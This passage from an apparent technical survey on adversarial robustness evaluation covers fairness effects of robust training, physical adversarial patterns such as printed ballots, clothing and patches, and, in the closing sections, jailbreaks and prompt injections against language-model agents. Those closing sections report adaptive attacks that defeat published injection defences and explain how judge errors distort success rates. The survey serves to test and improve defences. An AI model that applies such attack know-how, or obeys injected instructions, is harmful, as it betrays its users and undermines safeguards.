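A stricter budget made the reversal larger. At the strictest of the five settings, the logistic regression's demographic parity gap under attack was only 0.25 points, but its equal opportunity gap was 19.87 points in favour of women, larger than the original gap in favour of men. Its balanced accuracy under attack fell to 58.98%, below the ordinary model's 64.12%, so robust training no longer improved accuracy under attack.

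#### How far the results reach

The reversal is less certain for the logistic regression than for the network. Under attack, at the setting in the table, the logistic regression's equal opportunity gap was −6.49, 3.05 and −4.78 points for the three seeds, so the model still favoured men in one run. The network's gap was negative in all three. Part of this variation comes from the small number of high-earning women in each test set. The published rates imply that there are only about 340, which gives their true-positive rate a margin of error of about five points, against about two for men.

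The study covers one dataset and two small models. The test attack takes ten PGD steps from a single random start, and a stronger attack might cause more errors. It also tries to cause errors in general rather than to widen the gap, so an attacker who wanted to harm one group could do more damage. The attack used in training is weaker still, because its steps are so small that it can move a value by at most 0.1 standard deviations, although its nominal limit is 0.3.

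Rivas and Frank acknowledge that they did not test a parity budget with ordinary training, or PGD training with a fixed penalty for inequality. Without the first test, nobody can tell whether adversarial training contributed to the reversal. The example with 30 men and 10 women suggests that the parity budget alone could cause it.

### Closing a gap by making someone worse off

A developer can close a gap by raising the lower rate or by lowering the higher one. Critics call the second option levelling down, and object that it improves a fairness score without helping anyone. In the Adult study, for example, logistic regression under the parity budget gave the favourable prediction to about 84 fewer men per 1,000 on clean data, but to only about 10 more women per 1,000.

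| Logistic regression, clean data | Men: favourable predictions | Women: favourable predictions | Men: true-positive rate | Women: true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 26.20% | 7.26% | 61.62% | 49.41% |
| PGD training | 24.86% | 6.38% | 57.55% | 40.22% |
| PGD training with parity budget | 16.47% | 7.33% | 41.79% | 44.77% |

Some of the lost predictions were mistakes in the men's favour, which a fair system should correct. But the fall in the men's true-positive rate means that the model also rejected many men who earned more than $50,000. High-earning women did better than with PGD training alone but still worse than with ordinary training. Combining the defence with the parity budget therefore made the model worse at recognising high earners of both sexes, even though the gap was much smaller. With the neural network, however, the women's true-positive rate rose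 from 57.17% with ordinary training to 60.95% with the parity budget.

Levelling down is easier to defend for output classes than for groups of people. A man whom the model wrongly rejects because of a parity budget can complain of unequal treatment, a problem that doesn't arise when accuracy is traded between classes such as cats and automobiles. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) describes a training method that raised robust accuracy for cats and deer and slightly lowered it for some of the strongest classes. An attacker who can choose a class will choose the weakest, so a large gain on cats can justify a small loss on automobiles.

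Improving robust accuracy on the weakest classes can also lower the average too much. On CIFAR-100, WAT raised robust accuracy on the weakest tenth of the classes from 2.30% to 3.80%, compared with PGD adversarial training, but lowered the average from 21.78% to 17.52%. ABSLD raised both. A benchmark that published only NSD would show WAT as an improvement over PGD adversarial training and omit the four-point drop in the average.

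The best reply to the objection is to publish every class's and every group's own rates and not only the difference between them. Readers can then see who gained and who lost. For each model, with and without the defence and with and without the attack, a benchmark should give:

1. The robust accuracy and number of test images for every class, with margins of error, and the mean, the worst class and NSD.
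2. The size of every group, and the number of people in it with each true outcome.
3. Each group's rate of favourable predictions, true-positive rate and false-positive rate, where the task has a favourable outcome. For face recognition, the rates of false rejection and successful impersonation take their place.
4. Each group's attack success rate, with its denominator.
5. The results for every seed, because a gap can change direction between runs.

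Gaps are harder to measure when groups are small. In a group of 20 people, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, and publishing detailed results could identify individuals. Evaluators should recruit more people or mark the result as inconclusive. Merging the group into a larger one would give a more precise figure but could hide a gap affecting the people the comparison was meant to protect.

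## Testing whether results hold in the physical world

An attacker at the door camera can't edit the image file, so they have to print a pattern, wear it, and rely on enough of it reaching the classifier to cause an error. In *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) call an attack "physically realisable" if it still works after changes in printing, lighting and viewing angle. These changes weaken some attacks far more than others.

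### From the file to the camera

When an attacker prints an adversarial pattern for a spectacle frame, the printer is the first thing to alter it, because ink cannot reproduce every colour in the file and neighbouring dots run together. Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) measured the combined error from printing and scanning ballots in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*. For an attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, the scanned changes differed from the intended ones by about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 (roughly 16/255), so the error was about as large as the attack itself.

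Fabric further distorts a pattern because it folds, stretches and hangs differently on each body. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods in the Physical World*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in digital tests that a clothing pattern lost some of its effect when it shifted slightly on the wearer. Sunlight, shadows and lamps also brighten, darken or tint the colours.

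A pattern loses detail in the image as the camera moves away. One that is 90 pixels wide at 2 metres is only 20 pixels wide at 9 metres, so each pixel in the distant image averages the colours of about 20 pixels in the near one. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) points out that this averaging smooths away fine patterns and weakens the attack. Software can shrink the image further before classifying it. The detectors in the clothing study, for example, received images of 416 by 416 pixels.

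A flat pattern viewed at 45 degrees looks about 30% narrower, and a person wearing it hides part of it when they turn away. The camera then adds blur, noise and compression, which vary between camera models.

Attackers can plan for some of these losses by adding penalties to the quantity they minimise. One penalty discourages colours that the printer can't reproduce. Another, total variation, discourages abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. For a pattern with colour values c, where r is the row and s the column of a pixel,

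$$\text{TV}=\sum_{r}\sum_{s}\big[(c_{r+1,s}-c_{r,s})^2+(c_{r,s+1}-c_{r,s})^2\big]^{1/2}$$

A fine chequerboard of black and white pixels has a very high total variation, and a distant camera would record it as plain grey. Large blocks of colour have a lower total variation and remain visible from further away.

### Expectation over transformations

Attackers can also simulate the journey to the camera while they design the pattern. Expectation over transformations (EOT) searches for the pattern that works best on average over many simulated conditions. For an image x, a change δ, a correct answer y and a model f with loss L, the attacker solves

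$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\,L\big(f(t(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\,\big]$$

where t is one random combination of conditions and T is the full range of conditions. Evaluators of diffusion purifiers use the same kind of average, but over the defence's own random noise. For a printed pattern, each round has four steps:

1. The program draws a random rotation, size, brightness, contrast and amount of noise.
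2. It applies them to the pattern and pastes the result into a photograph.
3. It computes how a small change to each colour in the pattern would affect the model's error.
4. It averages these gradients over many draws and updates the pattern.

Clothing needs more complex transformations. Zhang and colleagues wrapped their patterns around a 3D model of a person, rendered it from different angles, and simulated bends in the cloth. They also shifted the pattern by a random amount in each round so that it would still work on people with different body shapes.

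An invented example shows what EOT gains and loses.

| Condition | Success of pattern A | Success of pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Digital file | 100% | 70% |
| 1 metre, facing the camera | 90% | 70% |
| 3 metres, facing the camera | 20% | 60% |
| 1 metre, turned 30 degrees | 10% | 60% |
| 3 metres, turned 30 degrees | 5% | 50% |
| Average | 45% | 62% |

EOT would select pattern B because it optimises average performance across conditions, even though A works better in the digital file. But an attacker who can face the door camera directly at close range would do better with A. Robust accuracy is about the worst case, so an evaluator who tests only one EOT pattern may underestimate the danger under the conditions an attacker would pick. It is safer to design one pattern for the whole range of conditions and another for those most favourable to the attacker.

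EOT also optimises a pattern only for the conditions in T. If the simulation leaves out rain or curved surfaces, the pattern may fail under those conditions because of the omission, not because the defence is strong.

A 2018 paper by Athalye and other researchers introduced the method and used it to make 3D-printed objects that a classifier mislabelled from many viewpoints. Around the same time, another team caused a classifier to label a stop sign as a speed limit sign by putting stickers on it. These experiments showed that physical attacks were possible, but they could not compare defences because they tested undefended models.

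### 144,000 printed ballots

Kamal and colleagues' ballot study is unusually large for a physical test. The classifiers tested, which no US election uses, label a small greyscale image of a voting bubble as filled or blank. In the study's scenario, the attacker takes control of a ballot printer and adds faint noise to blank bubbles before voters receive the ballots. If a classifier labels a noisy blank bubble as filled, the attacker's candidate can gain a vote.

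The researchers attacked four models: a simple linear classifier (SVM), two convolutional networks (VGG-16 and ResNet-20) and a transformer (CaiT). They ran six attacks at six budgets each, using 1,000 images for every combination of model, attack and budget and producing 144,000 adversarial examples. They printed the examples on a laser printer, up to 96 to a page, then scanned, aligned and cropped them. A separate network removed some of the scanning noise before classification.

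The table shows robust accuracy for the three strongest attacks at the budgets that the researchers treated as imperceptible.

| Model | ℓ∞, digital | ℓ∞, printed | ℓ2, digital | ℓ2, printed | ℓ1, digital | ℓ1, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 50.0% | 58.3% | 50.0% | 55.2% | 50.0% | 60.3% |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 94.6% | 50.0% | 70.8% |
| ResNet-20 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% | 97.1% |
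| CaiT | 50.0% | 54.0% | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.9% | 50.1% |

The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks were the strongest on digital images, while ℓ1 and ℓ2 were the strongest on printed ones. The other three attacks changed only one or 20 pixels, and none lowered accuracy on printed images below 91.9%.

Most of the evidence for this reversal comes from VGG-16, where ℓ∞ attacks went from complete success to complete failure, while ℓ1 attacks kept more than half of their effect. On CaiT, printed ℓ1 attacks succeeded on only two more images in 1,000 than ℓ2 attacks. On ResNet-20, hardly any printed attack worked. The model misclassified 2.9% of the ℓ1 prints, but it also misclassified 2.4% of prints with no attack, so most of those errors may have come from the printer and scanner.

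A robust accuracy of 50% can also overstate a model's robustness. Half of the images showed blank bubbles and half showed filled ones, and Kamal and colleagues report that models commonly misread every blank bubble while reading every filled one correctly. The attacker here only needs to make blank bubbles look filled, so CaiT's 50.1% may mean that almost every relevant attack succeeded. A benchmark should therefore report results for blank and filled bubbles separately.

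The attacks on CaiT, the most vulnerable model, may also have been too visible. Six election-security experts looked at printed examples and chose the noise level they considered imperceptible for each attack and model. The researchers then used the most common choice across all four models. For ℓ1, the most effective attack on CaiT, that was 20, but no expert chose a level above 4 for CaiT.

Kamal and colleagues compared the intended noise with the scanned noise on three measures of similarity and did not find that the most faithfully printed noise was the most effective. One of the single-pixel attacks was reproduced most accurately according to two of the measures, but it fooled none of the printed models. Evaluators therefore can't replace the physical test with a check of print quality.

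#### Attackers who cannot see the model

In a follow-up, *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, the same group (Acharya, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) tested attackers without access to the model's parameters. They printed 500 examples for each combination of eight attacks and eight models. Printing raised robust accuracy by 39.6 percentage points against the black-box Square Attack, but by 4.0 points against a white-box ℓ∞ attack. They concluded that printing weakens black-box attacks more than white-box attacks.

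Both of those figures are for CaiT. Comparing the two studies on all four models they share gives a less tidy result.

| Model | White-box ℓ∞: rise in accuracy after printing | Square Attack: rise in accuracy after printing |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | 8.3 points | 37.2 points |
| CaiT | 4.0 points | 39.6 points |
| VGG-16 | 100.0 points | 50.4 points |
| ResNet-20 | 100.0 points | 99.6 points |

The conclusion holds for SVM and CaiT. On VGG-16 and ResNet-20, both attacks failed completely when printed, so their gaps between digital and printed performance differ only because one attack worked better as a digital file. The effect of printing depends at least as much on the model as on what the attacker knows.

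Printing doesn't always help the defender either. Acharya and colleagues also computed attacks on a substitute network and tried them on the real classifiers. With an ℓ1 budget, the printed versions succeeded more often than the digital ones on six of the eight models. On CaiT, success rose from 0% to 18%. But for the printed test, the researchers had trained the substitute on scans instead of digital images, so printing alone may not explain the rise. A real attacker could collect scans too. An evaluator who ran only the digital test would have reported that CaiT was safe from this attack.

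### Clothes that defeat nine defences

Zhang and colleagues first ran a digital experiment on how patch size affects Feature Norm Clipping (FNC), a defence for person detectors that limits the unusually large values patches tend to produce inside the network. With a patch of the usual size, average precision was at least 53.01 with FNC and 37.30 without it. They then designed patches to defeat FNC and enlarged them. When the edges were 1.5 times as long, making the area 2.25 times as large, FNC no longer gave any clear benefit.

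Patches designed without FNC in mind remained ineffective at every size, with average precision above 60. A benchmark with one fixed patch size, or with patches designed only for the undefended detector, would not have revealed the weakness. Holding a very large board would look odd, so the researchers turned to patterned clothes, which cover even more of a person.

They designed patterns for four targets: the undefended detector, an adversarially trained one, one with FNC, and all three together. They had each pattern printed on cloth and made into a shirt and trousers. Two actors wore the clothes and turned in a circle in front of a camera. The attack succeeded on a video frame if the detector, at a confidence threshold of 0.5, drew no "person" box that matched the actor closely enough. The table gives the success rates for some of the defences.

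| Detector | Clothes designed for the undefended detector | Clothes designed for adversarial training | Clothes designed for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.09% | 67.97% | 96.09% |
| Adversarial training | 5.47% | 76.56% | 64.84% |
| IDBD | 25.00% | 50.78% | 69.53% |
| LGS | 28.12% | 78.91% | 82.81% |
| Jedi | 78.91% | 83.59% | 87.50% |
| SAC | 96.09% | 67.97% | 96.09% |
| FNC | 95.31% | 46.88% | 98.44% |

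The set designed for all three succeeded on about 96% of frames against the undefended detector (96.06% in the paper's abstract) and on at least 64.84% against each of nine defences. Only two of those defences were used to design the set, so the other seven were vulnerable to an attack that was not designed against them.

The results for adversarial training show why physical tests need adaptive attacks. Clothes designed to fool the undefended detector had an attack success rate of only 5.47% against the adversarially trained detector, but clothes designed to fool the trained detector had a rate of 76.56%. Its developers had trained it to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255, so the clothes were outside its stated threat model.

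SAC, which looks for patches and removes them, had exactly the same success rates as the undefended detector for every set of clothes. It apparently never recognised the clothes as an attack. On a camera facing this attacker, it would add running time without any benefit.

#### Angle and distance

Averages over a full turn hide large differences between angles. When the actors faced the camera from 4 metres, the set designed for all three targets succeeded on more than 80% of frames against every defence. Most defences did best when the actors stood side-on, because less of the pattern was visible. An attacker who walks straight towards a camera would therefore succeed more often than the 64.84% average.

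Distance from the camera affected the defences differently. In a test with the actors facing towards or away from the camera, LGS and another defence, UDF, became much more effective beyond 6 metres. Jedi and IDBD, which look for areas with unusually complex detail, worked better close up. A camera at a doorway might therefore need a different defence from one overlooking a car park.

#### How many independent trials?

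All the success rates in the clothing table are multiples of 1/128, which suggests that each was measured on 128 frames. If those frames were independent, the 64.84% rate would have a margin of error of about 8 points. But they show only two people, and neighbouring video frames are almost identical. If the correlation were 0.2, as used earlier for photographs of the same employee, 128 frames split evenly between the two actors would provide about as much information as nine independent trials, and the margin would be about 30 points.

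The 96% success rate on the undefended detector is still strong evidence that the clothes work on these two men's builds. The results are much weaker evidence for ranking IDBD above UDF, because the attack's success rates against them, 69.53% and 81.25%, differ by only 15 frames. The actors were between 178 and 188 centimetres tall and 22 to 28 years old, so the test can't show whether the defences protect detection of children or shorter adults equally well.

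### Four ways to run a physical test

Evaluators can test using full simulation, photographs, a laboratory rig or field trials. Each step towards the field costs more and gives them less control, but includes more of the conditions that could affect the attack.

| Method | Cost of testing another defence | Control over conditions | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Computing time only | Complete | Anything the program leaves out |
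| Patterns added to real photographs | Computing time only | High, but limited to the scenes photographed | Printing errors, folds and camera faults |
| Stored photographs of printed patterns | Computing time only | Fixed when the photographs were taken | Attacks designed for the new defence |
| Laboratory rig | Hours of filming | High | Weather, movement and ordinary behaviour |
| Field test | Days of work, with vehicles or volunteers | Low | Conditions that did not occur that day |

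A benchmark's title may not show whether its attacks are physical or digital. *REDPHYS* (Lou, Zheng and Zhao, 2026) presents a platform for testing "physical-world" models, such as systems that answer questions about driving scenes. "Physical-world" describes the models' tasks, and many of the attacks are digital changes to image files. Digital tests can be useful, but they don't measure whether results hold in the physical world.

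#### Simulation and photographs

Simulation allows comparisons that would be too expensive to print, such as PADetBench's test of 23 attacks on 48 detectors, but a defence may benefit from details of the rendering. In Zhang and colleagues' digital test of the clothes designed for all three targets, Jedi gave the highest average precision of the nine defences, but it ranked fifth in the filmed test. The researchers attribute its good digital result to unrealistic rendering, although with two actors some of the change in rank could be chance.

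*REAP* (2022) makes simulation more realistic by starting from photographs of real streets. It contains 14,651 traffic signs in 8,433 images. For each sign, it stores a transformation that gives an added patch the same size, tilt and lighting as the sign in the photograph. An algorithm proposed the annotations, and the researchers inspected each one and corrected errors by hand. Gradients can pass through the transformations, so an evaluator can also design a new attack for each defence.

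Stored photographs of real printed patches, like those in the APRICOT dataset, include printing errors and camera noise, and evaluators can run any new defence on them within minutes. But the attacks are fixed, so the results resemble those in the clothing table's column for the undefended detector. A defence could hold these attacks to the 5.47% success rate that adversarial training achieved in that column and still be vulnerable to a pattern designed to defeat it. Evaluators should use a stored collection to reject weak defences, but never as the only physical test.

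#### A laboratory rig

Bagley and colleagues wanted to compare patches without reprinting them or asking volunteers to hold the same pose. They fixed a screen to life-sized cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities, in a room with controlled lighting, and showed one patch after another in the same place. They filmed from 2 to 9 metres away, at angles of up to 45 degrees to either side and 20 degrees above or below. For each frame they recorded the detector's highest confidence score for a person.

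They also showed a black screen and a patch of random noise as controls. The detector became less confident at long distances even without an attack, so without these controls, some of that loss would have seemed to come from the adversarial patch.

The patches generally became less effective with distance and at extreme angles, but at some distances a patch did much better or worse than at neighbouring ones. Tests at only two or three distances would therefore be an unreliable guide to the distances between them. When real people wore or held the patches, most changes of position and angle made the attack fail, so successful attacks using a motionless cut-out may exaggerate the danger.

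Testing on a screen also leaves out some of the difficulties of a physical attack. A screen produces its own light and can show colours that a printer can't, so the researchers dropped the penalty for unprintable colours. A rig is good for choosing the strongest of 50 patterns, but evaluators should then print that pattern and test it again.

Bagley and colleagues say they physically tested their patches on detectors other than the one used to design them, but found the results "not good enough to be reported". Such omissions are common enough to matter, because readers will overestimate how often attacks work in the physical world if researchers publish only the successful ones. A benchmark should list every printed pattern, including those that failed.

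#### Field tests

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs could consistently fool a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. The attackers had no access to the system's internals. Success on one car shows that an attack is possible, but not how likely it is to work on another.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested commercial systems more broadly. Some published attacks succeeded every time against certain functions, but overall success rates were much lower than expected. One likely reason is spatial memorisation, a common design in which the system remembers the signs it has seen and where they were.

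Storing detected signs in memory can greatly change an attack's success rate. Suppose a car takes 30 pictures of a stop sign as it approaches, and a sticker has a 95% chance of hiding the sign in each, independently of the others. If the system stores the sign after one correct reading, the attack has to succeed in all 30 pictures, and the chance of that is 0.95 to the power of 30, or about 21%. The same memory would help an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, since one false reading might be enough. Even a 5% success rate per picture would then give about a 79% chance of success over 30 independent pictures.

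Neighbouring frames are not independent, so the real chances would differ. The example still shows why a test of a complete system should count whole approaches to a sign, or whole visits to the door, as well as single frames.

### Measuring physical transfer

A natural summary of physical transfer divides the physical success rate by the digital one:

$$\text{transfer ratio}=\frac{\text{physical attack success rate}}{\text{digital attack success rate}}$$

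A ratio of 1 means that nothing was lost in printing and photographing. It is informative about an attack, but misleading about a defence.

| | Digital success | Physical success | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 10% | 9% | 0.9 |
| Defence B | 80% | 56% | 0.7 |

Defence A is much safer than defence B against printed patterns, which succeed on 9% of attempts against A and 56% against B. Ranking by the ratio would still favour B, because a smaller share of the successful attacks against it survives printing. A does worse on the ratio because it stops most attacks before anyone prints them.

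The ratio also can't be calculated when an attack never succeeds digitally, because that would mean dividing by zero. Acharya and colleagues' ℓ1 attack on CaiT, for example, succeeded on 0% of digital images and 18% of printed ones. The destruction rate from the early printing experiments has a similar limit, since it counts only adversarial images that fooled the model in digital form.

Absolute rates avoid both problems. For each condition c, such as "3 metres, facing the camera, indoor light", evaluators should report

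$$\text{physical success rate}(c)=\frac{\text{attempts in condition } c \text{ in which the attack achieves its goal}}{\text{all attempts in condition } c}$$

Absolute rates also feed directly into estimates of harm. Kamal and colleagues derive how many altered ballots an attacker needs to reverse an election. If candidate B leads by a margin Δ and has a share p_b of the votes, each altered ballot moves the expected result by 1 + Δ − p_b, provided the noise always works. If it works with probability s, the attacker needs to alter at least a share of about

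$$\frac{\Delta}{s\,(1+\Delta-p_b)}$$

of all ballots. With a lead of 2 points and 50% of the votes for B, the share is 3.8% if every attack works and 38% if one in ten does. A transfer ratio would not allow anyone to make this calculation.

#### Controls

Evaluators should also run an undefended model on the same recordings, because a low attack success rate could result from a poor print of the adversarial pattern. If the pattern fools the undefended model on only 4% of attempts, a rate of 3% for the defended model is no evidence that the defence works.

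The volunteers should also wear a harmless printed pattern, because some defences treat any busy pattern as an attack and may erase the person along with it. In Zhang and colleagues' digital test, the undefended detector had an average precision of 88.52 when the clothes had random patterns, but adding SAC reduced it to 48.46. Their filmed test had no such control, so we can't tell how many of the misses would have happened with any colourful shirt.

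Suppose two invented defences have these rates of missed people.

| | Plain clothes | Harmless pattern | Adversarial pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 2% | 5% | 90% |
| Defence C | 3% | 40% | 50% |
| Defence D | 3% | 6% | 50% |

Defences C and D both cut the attack's success rate from 90% to 50%. But C also misses 40% of people in harmless patterned clothes, so D is clearly better. A test with only plain and adversarial clothes would not reveal this problem with C.

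In the ballot follow-up, one model correctly read every printed example that a black-box attack called ADBA had made for it, but misread exactly half of those made for each of the seven other models. It may have read any faint noise in a blank bubble as a mark. This control, using prints with random noise of the same strength, would have shown whether the adversarial pattern mattered.

The harmless pattern should resemble the adversarial one in size, colours and contrast. Fine random noise is a poor match at a distance, where it blurs into grey. Cutting the adversarial pattern into large blocks and shuffling them keeps the colours and much of the coarse detail. Evaluators should check digitally that the shuffled version doesn't fool the undefended model.

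### A test for the door camera

For the door camera, evaluators could film at three distances, three angles and two light levels, for a total of 18 conditions. Recording 20 volunteers for 10 seconds per condition with no frame, then with a harmless frame, then with an adversarial frame would take three hours, not counting changes between recordings. The undefended model and every defence can then classify the same footage.

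Each defence also needs a frame designed against it, using the methods for adaptive attacks described earlier. Filming each frame takes another hour, which is practical for the five or six leading defences but not for a hundred, so evaluators should first use the shared footage to eliminate the weakest. They should print at least two copies of each frame, ideally on different printers, because a single bad print could make a defence look strong.

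The evaluators should calculate a success rate for each volunteer and treat volunteers, not frames, as the independent trials. If these rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, 20 volunteers give a margin of error of about 9 points. With two volunteers, the margin would be wider than the whole scale from 0% to 100%. Recruiting 40 volunteers instead of 20 would reduce the margin to about 6 points and let the evaluators include more ages and skin tones.

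## Applying the protocol to language models and agents

Evaluators of image classifiers can limit how much an attack changes each colour value and compare every answer with a known label. Neither method works for a language model, which receives text and writes a reply, or for an agent, a system in which a language model also acts through software tools such as email or a web browser.

Attacks on these systems take two main forms. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get a reply that the developer trained the model not to give. In a prompt injection, the user is honest, but an attacker has planted instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. Refusal is often the right response to a jailbreak, but an agent that meets an injection should ignore the planted instructions and finish the user's task. A defence that makes the agent abandon the task has therefore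 failed, even if it blocks the attacker's instructions.

### Limits on the attacker

Researchers have no agreed perturbation budget for text. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while rewriting a whole paragraph can leave its meaning intact, so the number of changed characters is a poor basis for a limit. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that most attacks on language models have no constraint except that they must consist of text.

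Evaluators can instead limit what the attacker can write and how many attempts they get. For an office assistant, the threat model might let the attacker write one email, know how the defence works, and try up to 800 versions of the email. Evaluators can then plot attack success against the number of attempts, much as a robustness curve plots accuracy against epsilon.

Finding attacks is also harder because PGD relies on small steps, and words are discrete. Schwinn and colleagues report that automated attacks typically succeed well below 100% of the time even on undefended models, and that human attackers succeed more often.

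Evaluators can't expose a faulty attack on a language model by giving it a very large budget, as they can with images, because even an attacker with no limits may fail to find a jailbreak that exists. A low success rate can therefore mean either a strong defence or a weak search.

### How judge error changes a success rate

Someone also has to decide whether a reply to a jailbreak is harmful. Reading thousands of replies is slow, so researchers usually give the task to another language model, called the judge. If the true success rate is s, and the judge flags a share t of harmful replies and a share f of harmless ones, the measured rate is

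$$m = t\,s + f\,(1-s)$$

Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful replies and 10% of harmless ones. Defence A halves the number of harmful replies. Defence B prevents none, but changes the style of replies so that the judge flags only 2% of harmless ones. The table gives the results for 1,000 attacks on each system.

| System | Harmful replies | Harmful replies flagged | Harmless replies flagged | Measured success |
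|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 90 | 90 | 18.0% |
| Defence A | 50 | 45 | 95 | 14.0% |
| Defence B | 100 | 90 | 18 | 10.8% |

A benchmark that relied on this judge would rank B first, although only A offers any protection. Evaluators who know the judge's error rates can recover the true attack success rate as (m − f)/(t − f), which gives 5% for A. But they need to measure the error rates separately for each defence. If they used the original 10% error rate on harmless replies for B, the formula would put the attack success rate against B at 1% instead of the true 10%.

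Repeated attempts make false alarms more damaging. Some attacks try up to 10,000 variations of a request and count as successful if the judge flags any reply. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, a model that never writes anything harmful would still have a 63% chance of failing each request after 10,000 variations.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured such errors on 6,642 replies from four open models under five attack methods. One judge had flagged every reply as harmful, but human labellers agreed on only 1,437 of them, or about 22%. Four other judges did only slightly better than chance on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem, because sometimes they were all wrong about the same reply.

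The paper corrects an attack's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are truly harmful. In one comparison, this correction moved an attack based on repeated sampling from first place to last.

The near-chance accuracy applies to replies that a first judge had already flagged as harmful. These included few plain refusals, which are easier to classify. Nobody labelled the replies that the first judge passed, so the study can't show how many harmful replies that judge missed, and the correction can only lower a success rate. In the example above, it would lower the undefended system's rate from 18% to 9%, slightly below the true 10%. For each defence, evaluators should ask people to label a random sample of both flagged and unflagged replies.

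A benchmark can often score attacks on agents without a judge. If the attacker wants the agent to send an email to a certain address, a program can check whether the agent sent it.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Some add instructions to the prompt, some retrain the model, and some use a separate detector to filter text. Two others rely on a test whose details the attacker is not supposed to know.

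For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. They used gradients, reinforcement learning, an automated search guided by a language model, and a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited the scoring.

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, rose from a reported 2% to 96%. It reached 100% against two other training methods, Circuit Breakers and StruQ, and 98% against RPO, an optimised safety prompt. Data Sentinel, a detector with a secret test, was originally reported to miss almost no attacks, but the new attack got past it every time.

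These figures come from different tasks and attacks, so they can't be used to rank the twelve defences. The researchers made a fairer comparison by running the same search against several defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks. The table gives their results for agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search |
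|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75.3% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73.2% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | 72.2% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 58.8% | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | 57.7% | 0% | 89% |
| Protect AI | 39.2% | 15% | 90% |
| PIGuard | 39.2% | 0% | 71% |

MELON and PIGuard both look perfect against the fixed attack. PIGuard also did best against the search, but the agent completed barely half as many harmless tasks with it as without it. A buyer who saw only the attack results would not know how much harmless work PIGuard had blocked.

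The fixed attack was even less informative for GPT-5 Mini because it never succeeded, with or without a defence, so every defence appeared to work. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases with no defence and 47% with Spotlighting, which marks text to show the model what to trust.

This result doesn't fit Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that such prompt-based defences offer no extra robustness. With 80 cases, the difference is almost four standard errors, and the agent completed slightly more harmless tasks with Spotlighting than without it. However, the researchers ran only one search per case, and the search's success varied a lot between runs. They expect that more attempts would also defeat GPT-5 Mini, so Spotlighting may only slow down a persistent attacker.

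On 29 scenarios that both competition participants and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the people, because many of them worked on each scenario and the search had one run of up to 800 queries. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

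Success per submission is a misleading measure in such a contest. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 23.8% with PromptGuard. The detector probably didn't help the attackers. Contestants earned more points for shorter texts, so anyone who had found a text that worked had a reason to submit many variations of it. Evaluators should instead report the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeds within a stated number of attempts.

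The study also left out agents that plan all their actions before reading any outside text. Injected instructions can't change such a plan, so the attack would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. The twelve results are therefore strong evidence against the defences tested, but not against this design. These agents can handle only some tasks, because many require reading a document before deciding what to do.

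### Fixed and adaptive tests on different cases

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on seven prompt-injection defences, recording the highest attack success rate against each. On Qwen3-4B, a small model, the average of these rates rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 points. Fixed attacks had low success rates against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, but adaptive attacks against this group succeeded up to 50% of the time.

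The two tests used different cases, though. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases. Running every adaptive attack on all 420 would have been too expensive, so the researchers ran those on 40 cases they had selected as vulnerable. If a fixed attack succeeded on 5% of the full set, or 21 cases, and all 21 were among the selected 40, its success rate on those 40 would be 52.5% without any adaptation.

The increase is therefore an unreliable measure of what adaptation adds. Running the fixed attacks on the same 40 cases would separate the two effects. The sample is also small, so a 50% rate has a margin of error of about 15 points. The direction of the result is still credible because it agrees with the larger increases Nasr and colleagues found on matching cases.

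RETA, He and colleagues' own defence, trains the model to check whether each action follows from the user's request. Across six adaptive attacks, the average success rate was 2.92% on one model and 3.75% on the other. With 40 cases per attack, that would be 7 and 9 successes in 240 attempts. If each success came from a different case, an attacker who could use all six attacks would succeed on 17.5% of cases on the first model and 22.5% on the second. RETA still did far better than the older defences, but an outside team needs to attack it, and the results should include the share of cases in which at least one attack succeeds.

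### Agents that browse the web

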